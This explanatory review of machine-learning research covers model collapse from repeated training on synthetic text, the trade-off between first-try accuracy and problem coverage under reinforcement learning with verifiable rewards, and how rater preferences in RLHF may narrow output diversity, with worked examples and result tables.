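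Even the drift in a single series of models looks different from the average across many series. Suresh and colleagues prove that the mean eventually settles in each series, so the average distance must grow because a few series drift extremely far. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should define collapse by what is likely to happen in one series, since nobody can afford to train many series of large models and average them.

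### Which measurements noticed?

If early collapse affects only rare outcomes, average test performance may not reveal it. Zhang proposes monitoring the entropy of the model's predictions. In the GPT-2 experiment from the previous section, entropy was already falling while held-out perplexity was still improving. The results were different in a second run, in which 10% of the training text was real.

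| Round | Entropy, ordinary loop | Perplexity, ordinary loop | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity, 10% real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

Zhang's main evidence for an early warning comes from five runs of a smaller model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The warning sign was entropy falling below half its initial value. When entropy alone was ambiguous, a similar drop in how much the model's internal representations changed between rounds also counted. Visible collapse meant perplexity passed five times its best value and never recovered. The warning preceded visible collapse in all five runs, by a median of two rounds.

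That lead depends heavily on the thresholds. In the ordinary GPT-2 loop, entropy fell below half its initial value only in round 4, when perplexity was already more than twice its best value. A developer who stopped when perplexity began to rise would have stopped a round earlier. The warning would also have been a false alarm in the run with 10% real text, where entropy was below half its initial value by round 2 but perplexity never passed 34.0 and finished slightly better than it started.

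Perplexity may also have improved at first because the model was still training on real text. In the TinyStories experiment, the planned share of synthetic text rose in steps from 25% to 50%, 75% and 100%. The paper doesn't give a schedule for GPT-2, but if it was the same, at least half the training text was real in the first two rounds and none was in round 4. That could explain why the model first got better at predicting real text, and why perplexity doubled in round 4.

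Zhang's repair experiment provides better evidence about hidden damage. Zhang trained the models from rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 of one TinyStories run for 400 more steps each, on a mixture with 0.5% real text. Their perplexities were then 64, 57, 92 and 124, so the later models were harder to repair, although round 4 was easier than round 2. With 10% real text and 1,600 steps, all four ended between 37 and 41. Perplexity doesn't measure whether the models also recovered the rare content.

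To prevent collapse, Zhang built a regulator that reduces the share of synthetic text as entropy falls. It worked in all five TinyStories runs, with an average final perplexity of 11.91. But a constant synthetic share of 27%, the regulator's average, did slightly better at 10.94. Zhang answers that a developer would not know the right constant in advance and that a regulator could adapt to changing data. That is reasonable, but the experiments don't test changing data, and so far the benefit seems to come from using less synthetic text.

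*Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a different kind of damage, a stage in which a model still answers in the right format but gets the facts wrong. The paper calls this stage "knowledge collapse", a term Peterson uses for an effect on people. The researchers repeatedly trained the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on Wikipedia text in which 25%, 50% or 100% of the passages were the previous model's continuations. They tested it on 100 questions from each of five subjects in MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark.

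On one question about Spanish motives in the Americas, the original model correctly chose territorial expansion with a probability of 0.999. After six rounds of training with 25% synthetic text, the model chose escape from oppression at home with a probability of 0.936 and added that this was explicit in the text. With only synthetic text, its answers were incoherent by round 4.

Accuracy and held-out perplexity both showed the damage, but the models could stay fluent and confident after they had begun getting facts wrong. In the fully synthetic runs, the models' perplexity on their own output stayed flat between rounds 5 and 10, while their perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose. A score for whether the answer followed from the correct one even rose late in the process, because long stretches of gibberish happened to share words with the correct answer.

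These exam questions are mostly about well-known facts, so the experiment shows that the models lost knowledge, but not that they lost rare knowledge in particular. Some of the lost accuracy also reflects trouble with the test format. On US history with 50% synthetic text, average accuracy was 72% with short-answer prompts and 41% with prompts that included worked examples. No run used only real text for the same number of rounds, so it is hard to tell how much damage came from repeated retraining itself.

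Keisha and colleagues slowed the decline on world religions from 0.84 to 0.05 percentage points per round by training only on Wikipedia passages about religion. This protects the test score on that subject, but it seems poorly suited to preserving a broad range of knowledge.

### Keeping the human text

Many collapse experiments throw away the old data after each round, which developers have no reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, either replacing the data each round or adding the new synthetic data to everything collected before. Test loss rose when they replaced the data, but stayed the same or fell when they accumulated it. The size of the training set alone doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on a growing set of purely synthetic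 text still got worse, though more slowly.

The idealised loop shows why accumulation helps so much. In round i, the new sample is one of i equal batches, so its random errors shift the overall shares only 1/i as much as they would with replacement. The expected loss of diversity is proportional to the square of that shift, so it is 1/(n × i²) in round i instead of 1/n. Since the series 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... adds up to about 0.645, infinitely many rounds of accumulation lose less diversity than one round of replacement. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof for linear models uses the same kind of series. With replacement, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but with accumulation it never exceeds a fixed limit.

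Accumulation also keeps every outcome in the human data permanently available, but an outcome's share of the total can still shrink. If top-p sampling removes the rarest 10% of outcomes from every synthetic batch, those outcomes fall from 10% of the data to 1% after nine batches.

Something like this may have happened in the paper's image experiment, in which Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of simple image generators on photographs of celebrities. With accumulation, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. The test error also rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. For language, the paper reports only that test loss stayed low and samples remained readable. The language experiment can't show what happens to the rare parts of human writing, because its "real" text came from TinyStories,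 a collection written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Theoretical work from 2026 is mixed on how much human data is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) finds that more is needed than earlier work implied. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another and concludes that synthetic data doesn't by itself cause collapse. A model can train entirely on another model's output and remain stable if the chain of sources behind it is stable. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) investigates another possible safeguard, training on the outputs of several different models.

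Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Under some, any increase in test loss counts as collapse, while others require the loss to grow without limit. Still others refer to shrinking variance, vanishing tails, merged or missing categories, invented data, or a change in how much a model gains from more data. Two research teams even disagreed about the same image experiment, in which a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had increased, and the other said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped increasing.

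Definitions of collapse still differ in newer work. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as falling performance, which would exclude a model that has lost its tail but still scores well.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic rise in average loss is unlikely if developers keep real data and continue to improve their datasets. But they expect that "real tail data and modes will be lost" to some unknown extent, and they note that nobody had yet connected the results on accumulation to any definition of collapse other than average loss. Two of them, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation paper, so the two papers aren't independent.

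### Can a little synthetic text stop progress?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about mixing real and synthetic data. They study linear regression, where a model predicts a number from d input variables. When the number of training examples n is much larger than d, the test error is approximately

σ² × d/n + s² × c²,

where σ² is the noise in the data, s is the share of synthetic examples, and c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic examples differs from the true one. More data shrinks the part of the error due to noise but leaves s²c² unchanged. Unless the synthetic share falls towards zero, the error eventually stops improving.

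This is the source of the common claim that 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. The survey *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the figure as 0.1%. In this formula any fixed share has some effect, so neither number is a threshold. If σ² and c² are both 1, a synthetic share of 10% adds 0.01 to the error, which equals the noise contribution at 100 examples per input variable. A share of 1% adds only 0.0001, which equals the noise contribution at 10,000 examples per variable.

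The formula doesn't contradict the results on accumulation, because both could hold for the same model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that the error can stay bounded over many rounds, and Dohmatob and colleagues show that it can stop falling as the dataset grows.

It is less clear how well the regression result carries over to language models. The theory holds c² fixed, although a better generator should make it smaller. Dohmatob and colleagues also tested GPT-2 models on simple stories and found that moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the gains from more data. They did not observe the plateau they expected. In a separate test with only synthetic stories, deeper models did better than shallower ones below about 10 billion training tokens and worse above 30 billion.

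In a much larger test at Meta, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained over 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The synthetic text included web pages that a model had rephrased and textbook chapters that a model had written from scratch. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same test loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone.

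Textbook-style generated text was less useful than rephrased text. Models trained only on textbook-style text did notably worse than models trained on web text. Models trained on a mixture with one-third textbooks overtook the web-text models after about 20 billion tokens, but those trained on a mixture with two-thirds did not. Rephrasing may work better because it starts from a human document and keeps its subject and much of its content, while a generated textbook depends more on what the model tends to write.

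These results are strong evidence against the idea that any synthetic text makes a model worse on average, but weaker evidence about the tail, because each model trained for only one round and the main measure was average loss on 14 collections of English text and Wikipedia. Kang and colleagues also compared the training sets' vocabularies and found that synthetic text had a slightly narrower range of words than web text. Web text's word frequencies were closest to those of the test collections, but the mixtures still scored better. Losses were especially high on some words, such as the Danish "hvor", that were common in the test collections but rare or absent in a training set. No training set, not even the web-only one, covered all of these words.

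## Does training on checkable problems trade range for first-try accuracy?

A program can grade many answers in mathematics and programming by comparing the final result with a known one or running the code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on such grades. The model attempts a problem several times, a checker gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This method gave OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 much of their reasoning skill. Unlike preference training, RLVR needs no human raters, so raters' tastes can't be the cause if the range of outputs shrinks.

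In theory, training on checkable problems should not narrow a model's range, though measurements on real models often differ from this prediction. When all correct answers earn the same reward, the exponential reweighting formula preserves their relative probabilities. It also raises the chance of success on every problem the model could already sometimes solve.

### Counting successes in many tries

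The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is first-try accuracy. At large k, pass@k estimates problem coverage, the set of problems a model can solve at all. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, at least one of k independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A problem the model solves on 1% of tries therefore adds 0.01 to the pass@1 total but 0.92 to the pass@256 total.

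Since nobody knows p, researchers draw n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. This estimator is unbiased, which means that its errors cancel out on average, whereas putting c/n in place of p in the earlier formula gives values that are too low on average. With one correct answer in 256, the estimator gives 1/256 at k = 1, one half at k = 128 and 1 at k = 256. At the far end of the curve, a single success decides whether the problem counts.

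A small example shows how first-try accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose strategy A always solves 90% of the problems, strategy B always solves the other 10%, and neither solves any of the other's problems. The model can't tell which kind of problem it has, so it picks a strategy at random, with the same probabilities each time. Training shifts these probabilities from 50/50 to 99/1 in favor of A.

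| k | Pass@k at 50/50 | Pass@k at 99/1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.892 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.903 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.904 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.910 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.963 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The 99/1 model is far better for a user who asks once, and worse for anyone who can try four times and check the results. But it can still produce strategy B, and with 1,000 tries the difference disappears. If training had cut B to one in a million, pass@1000 would be only about 0.900. A drop in pass@k at one value of k doesn't show whether a solution has become rarer or is practically gone.

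### Where the curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such a crossing in real models. For mathematics, they mainly compared base versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion), each with a version that other researchers had trained by RLVR. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American competition. Both models in a pair got the same prompt and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The temperature was 0.6 and top-p was 0.95, settings that suppress some rare outputs in both. They drew 128 answers per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the smallest ones.

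The trained models were ahead with one try (k = 1). The base models gained more from extra tries and overtook the trained models on every benchmark after tens or hundreds of them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The pattern was similar for programming problems and for mathematics problems with pictures.

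On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a block of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

Part of the gain at k = 1 may have little to do with reasoning. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, and without them the models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text. A model that learned only to present its answers properly would score much higher on the first try.

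How much coverage the model lost depended heavily on how long training lasted. In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves using GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. They trained it on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
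| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps raised first-try accuracy by 15 points and lowered coverage by 0.8 points, or about seven problems. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by only 3.2 points and lowered coverage by 4.4 points. Three of the five other algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried ended with slightly higher coverage than the base model at k = 256. Accuracy could therefore rise a lot with almost no loss of coverage, at least early in training.

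Lower entropy accounts for only part of the loss of range. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were about as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty with the common weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR finds no reasoning that the base model lacked. Part of their evidence is that the base model gives high probability to solutions written by the trained model, but they checked this on only two problems. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised the whole pass@k curve. The limit they describe therefore applies to learning from a model's own attempts, not to all further training.

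### Why rarely solved problems are at risk

GRPO compares a model's attempts with one another. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38, so training pushes the model strongly towards the correct answer. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to that update.

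*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) argues that coverage falls because training often misses the base model's rare correct solutions. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92), and the model learns nothing from them. The same problem usually counts as solved in the base model's pass@256, because 256 attempts have a 92% chance of including at least one success. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the weights that all problems share. These changes can make the rare solution even less likely before training has reinforced it, although no reward favoured a wrong answer.

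The numbers from the Omni-MATH experiment make this plausible. The model made eight attempts at each of 128 problems per step, so over 450 steps it made about 230 attempts at each training problem. If it solved a problem 1% of the time and that rate didn't change, it would solve the problem two or three times on average over the whole run, with a 10% chance of never solving it. Coverage fell even on the problems the model trained on, from 67.2% to 64.3%, while first-try accuracy on them rose from 9.9% to 42.5%.

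Zhou's remedy, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, treats problems differently according to how the base model does on them. It draws eight answers from the base model. If at least one is correct, the problem gets ordinary GRPO training. If none is, training ignores the reward and only penalises the model for moving away from the base model on that problem. This protects about 70% of the problems. Averaged over three training runs, the Omni-MATH results were as follows:

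| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 39.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 49.6% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with base anchoring | 29.0% | 58.0% | 73.0% |

Zhou reports that the damage from ordinary GRPO was concentrated on problems that the base model solved roughly 0.2% to 10% of the time, as the theory predicts. On those problems, GRPO lowered pass@256 by 39 points, while anchoring raised it by 2. In single runs, simpler remedies such as a KL penalty on every problem, an entropy bonus or stopping early kept some coverage, but none matched anchoring on both measures.

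These figures need an independent check. The results for the base model and the first GRPO run match Yue and colleagues' published numbers to the decimal, although the two papers describe different training settings, so Zhou's paper is not clearly a separate replication. Its counts of lost problems also conflict, with GRPO losing an average of 654 rarely solved problems but only 201 problems of all kinds. The argument about groups without a correct answer doesn't depend on those counts, but the evidence that anchoring fixes the problem depends on the experiment being reliable.

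### Does every gain have a price?

Zhou's explanation involves bad luck in sampling. In the example with strategies A and B, however, the loss was a matter of arithmetic. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, generalises that example. The model chooses strategy j with probability wⱼ, and strategy j solves problem x with a fixed probability qₓⱼ, so the chance of solving x is

pₓ = Σ wⱼ qₓⱼ.

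Liu's key assumption is exclusive specialisation, meaning that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. Under this assumption, every change in the probabilities wⱼ that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. This is because the wⱼ add up to one, so any change takes probability from some strategy, and the model then solves that strategy's exclusive problems less often.

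It is not enough for each strategy to be the best at something. Liu gives a counterexample with three strategies and three problems:

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 | 60/40 mix of 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 100% | 90% | 96% | 96% |
| Problem 2 | 90% | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Problem 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Each strategy is the best on one problem. But a model that switches from the 60/40 mix to strategy 3 does at least as well on every problem, and its average rises from 80% to 97.3%.

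Liu also shows that there are no such free gains exactly when every problem can be given a positive weight so that all strategies have the same weighted total of successes. In the example with A and B, B's problems would need nine times the weight of A's. No such weights exist for the table above.

Training can lower the success rate on some problem without making the pass@k curves cross. To show that they cross, Liu also assumes that only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems. Training then takes probability from those strategies, so the base model has the higher pass@k at large k. If a generally successful strategy can also solve the hardest problems, the success rate still falls on some problem, but the curves may never cross. Liu also proves that the success rate would not fall on any problem if each had its own separate set of probabilities and training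 followed the exact gradient. This fits Zhou's suggestion that easy problems do their damage through shared weights.

Liu's conclusion, "Reinforcement cannot widen the reasoning frontier", claims more than the theorem supports. The theorem assumes a fixed set of strategies with fixed success rates, so training can change how often each strategy is used but can't improve one or add another. A real network's weights determine both how often it tries a strategy and how well it carries that strategy out. The theorem shows what happens if RLVR only redistributes probability, but whether RLVR does only that is the point in dispute.

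The only real results Liu examines are Zhou's. On Omni-MATH, GRPO leads the base model by 14.9 points at k = 1 and by 3.0 at k = 64, but trails it by 0.8 at k = 256. The curves cross once, as the theory allows. Base anchoring stays ahead throughout. Liu suggests that its drawback may appear beyond 256 tries, which the data can neither confirm nor rule out.

### Are the extra solutions lucky guesses?

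Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. A high pass@1024 on these problems therefore need not reflect mathematical ability. RLVR could even look harmful because it removes guesses. If a model used to give varied wrong answers and now gives the same one every time, its pass@k falls although it has lost no skill.

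Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts an attempt as a success only if both the written reasoning (chain of thought) and the final answer are correct. They conclude that RLVR promotes correct reasoning and that their measure resolves the conflict among earlier results. If they are right, some of the base models' lead at large k comes from correct answers with faulty reasoning.

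To check the models' reasoning, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest solved problems themselves. On GSM8K, each model had 25 problems that it solved in some attempts but less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of its problems, and the trained model to 23. For AIME 2024, the researchers first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems, the base model had sound solutions to five of six, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model to four of six.

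This check shows that base models can reason their way to answers they rarely give. It is much weaker evidence that RLVR reduces the number of problems a model can solve by sound reasoning, because each comparison depends on a single problem. It also doesn't replace a full pass@k curve that counts only sound solutions.

Programming problems give better evidence, since a random guess is unlikely to pass a set of tests. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) trained a small Qwen coding model with GRPO and tested it on MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems. Over three runs, pass@1 rose from 42.3% to 56.7%, while pass@256 fell from 91.5% to 85.6%, with 95% margins of about one point. Lucky guesses can hardly explain a loss that large, so at least some of the narrowing is real.

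### Problems lost and problems gained

Pass@k is an average, so it gives only the net change. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", in Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. Such results show that a model trained on checkable problems can be highly capable, but not whether it has lost the ability to solve other problems it once could.

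Kim and colleagues counted losses and gains separately for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. They averaged the shares over five benchmarks and allowed 256 tries per problem. They also tested their own method, Flat-GRPO, which looks for weights where small changes affect the training objective less.

| Which model solved the problem | With GRPO | With Flat-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Both base and trained | 57.7% | 61.2% |
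| Only the base model | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Only the trained model | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| Neither | 30.6% | 29.7% |

GRPO lost 6.3% of all problems and gained 5.4%, so about 12% of problems changed status, though the net loss was less than one percentage point. Flat-GRPO gained more problems than it lost, so learning from these rewards does not have to cause a net loss.

Some of the turnover is probably chance. If a model solves a problem 0.3% of the time, it has a 54% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If the same model were run twice with 256 tries each, the problem would look lost about a quarter of the time and newly solved about another quarter. Comparing the base model with a second sample of itself would show how much of the 6.3% and the 5.4% to attribute to training.

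Kim and colleagues also tracked pairs of correct answers to the same problem, one likely and one unlikely. With their method, the probability gap between the two stayed smaller than with ordinary GRPO, and the unlikely answers kept more probability. Pass@k can't measure this variety within a single problem because it treats all correct answers alike.

Which problems a model trains on seems to matter a great deal. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) divided a set of competition problems by how often a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved them. They then trained separate copies of the model for 512 steps each and measured pass@128.

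| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on easy problems reduced coverage on all three tests, while training on hard ones raised it slightly on two and reduced it slightly on the third. When the researchers extended the hard-only training to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell because the model began to fail on easier problems, but pass@128 kept rising on problems the base model had never solved. The researchers chose those problems because the base model had failed them, so chance would produce some successes, but it wouldn't produce a steady increase during training.

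Nguyen and colleagues attribute the pattern to primacy bias, the tendency of a network to rely on what it learned first. They compared several publicly released models with straight-line extrapolations from their starting models. The extrapolations closely matched the RLVR models (KL divergences between 0.04 and 0.13) but not two models trained to imitate example solutions (12.7 and 17.9). RLVR apparently changed the models' internal features very little, which would make it easier to improve on familiar problems than to learn new kinds.

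This could reconcile Yue and colleagues' results with those of *ProRL* (2025), which reports wider coverage after prolonged reinforcement learning. According to Nguyen and colleagues, coverage widened mainly on tasks that the starting model did badly. The model has little to forget on such tasks, so new successes dominate the average. The base model already does well on standard mathematics benchmarks when given enough tries, so forgetting can outweigh the gains there. The explanation is reasonable, but a direct test would train one model for a long time and track gains and losses separately on familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

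A comparison of GRPO with evolution strategies gives the idea some support. Evolution strategies add random noise to a model's weights to create many slightly different versions, score each one, and move the weights towards the versions that did best. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three models on GSM8K, whose problems the models already solved 70% to 92% of the time on the first try, and tested them on six tasks, including science questions and programming. In 15 of the 18 pairings of model and task, GRPO reduced coverage below its starting point at both k = 16 and k = 32, so the harm from narrow training on easy mathematics extended to other subjects.

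The researchers also trained a fourth model on harder mathematics problems. GRPO raised its average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 47.7% to 52.9% at k = 1 and from 77.4% to 78.0% at k = 32. The test stopped at 32 tries, so the original model might still score higher than the trained one if both were given more tries.

Evolution strategies kept more coverage than GRPO but usually gained less accuracy. For the Llama model in the GSM8K experiment, GRPO raised average pass@1 from 44.1% to 47.1% and lowered pass@32 from 78.6% to 77.0%, while evolution strategies raised pass@1 to 45.9% and pass@32 to 80.4%. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, evolution strategies left pass@32 almost unchanged and lowered pass@1 from 60.1% to 59.6%. The two methods used similar amounts of compute and learned from the same kind of reward, so the loss of coverage depends on both the reward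 and how the algorithm uses it.

The largest gains in coverage come from a method that adds outside help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first give a model 256 tries at every training problem to find the limit of its ability. They choose 20 problems near that limit, half of them just beyond it, and train the model on a teacher's written solutions. They then apply ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and run the whole cycle three times. The table shows the average change in pass@256 from the starting model, in percentage points, across MATH500 and two years of AIME.

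| Starting model | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.0 | +11.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +14.2 | +17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −14.9 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +2.0 | +5.8 |
| Average | −0.5 | +9.8 |

Ordinary RLVR changed coverage by −15 to +14 points, depending on the model, so neither an average near zero nor a general claim that RLVR narrows or widens coverage summarizes the results well. The curriculum method improved all five models. This doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, because the teacher's solutions, like distillation, give the model something its own attempts didn't contain.

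Some of the gains may also come from the test conditions. The DeepSeek model was built for long mathematical reasoning, yet it scored 0% at k = 1 on AIME 2024 both before and after training. That suggests that a limit on answer length or a formatting problem lowered its score. If so, training could have raised pass@256 by teaching models to finish within the limit, without teaching them any new mathematics.

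## Why do human raters and LLM judges miss sameness?

No automatic checker can grade a joke, a poem or a piece of advice, so developers ask people or other language models which of two answers is better, and then train on those judgments. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn base models into chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### What a comparison records

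Preference training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The model then writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices, developers fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and one answer and outputs a number r. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

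Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a lead of 1 raises the higher-reward answer's chance to 73%. In the last step, reinforcement learning raises the model's average reward, usually with a KL penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains on the chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

A rater who compares two jokes about coffee can't tell from them which joke the model will tell the next person. The reward model scores one answer at a time, so a joke gets the same reward the thousandth time it appears as the first. If both answers in a pair are identical, the rater has no basis for choosing one, and the pair doesn't affect the fitted rewards.

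*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. RLHF did better than supervised fine-tuning on inputs unlike the training data, but its outputs were less diverse. These results are compatible because generalisation is about how good the answers to new prompts are, and diversity is about how much the answers to one prompt differ.

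### How a slight taste grows

Raters might cause narrowing if they like familiar text a little too much. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and cite psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure and find easily read text more truthful. They write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln p₀(y),

where r_true is the real quality of answer y, p₀(y) is its probability under the base model, and α measures the taste for the familiar. Putting this into the exponential reweighting formula gives an optimum proportional to

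p₀(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Any positive α makes γ greater than one, which sharpens the distribution as a low temperature does.

Suppose that three equally good jokes have base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that α is only 0.05. Raters would then pick the commonest joke over the rarest 51.1% of the time, a bias that would be hard to notice. The optimum depends on β, the weight of the KL penalty:

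| β | γ | Common joke | Middle joke | Rare joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 1 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.02 | 3.5 | 82.8% | 13.9% | 3.4% |
| 0.01 | 6 | 95.2% | 4.4% | 0.4% |

Best-of-n sampling amplifies a slight preference without any training. If a model is equally likely to produce any of ten jokes and the developer keeps the highest-reward one from 16 draws, the developer will end up with the top-ranked joke 81% of the time, however small its lead in reward.

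### Does the evidence point to the raters?

To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more typical answer, meaning the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability, also got the higher helpfulness rating. This happened more often than chance, and the estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer's chance of getting the higher rating was 17 to 19 percentage points greater when it was one standard deviation more typical than the other answer than when it was one standard deviation less typical.

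This is good evidence that typical answers win more often, but weaker evidence that raters are biased. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more predictable. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs where both had the same helpfulness score. The paper takes this as a sign that comparisons detect finer differences in quality than scores do, but a shared taste among annotators could produce the same figure.

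The estimate is also of little use for predicting how much narrowing to expect. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality as the average log-probability per token, but their formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For 100-token answers, 0.57 on the first scale is 0.0057 on the second. That gives a γ of 1.06 at β = 0.1, which is almost no sharpening, and 6.7 at β = 0.001, which is a lot.

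A broader check used five base models and 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The preferred answer was the more typical one 54% to 62% of the time. But the check did not control for correctness. GPT-4, rather than people, labelled one of the datasets, and another had mixed sources.

In one experiment, most of the loss of diversity came before preference training, which suggests that raters' taste was not the main cause. Zhang and colleagues had versions of Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, from different stages of training continue poems. They scored diversity as one minus the average similarity between answers. The base model scored 45.4%, which fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after preference training with DPO. About 70% of the drop therefore came before preference training, although DPO then roughly halved the remaining diversity.

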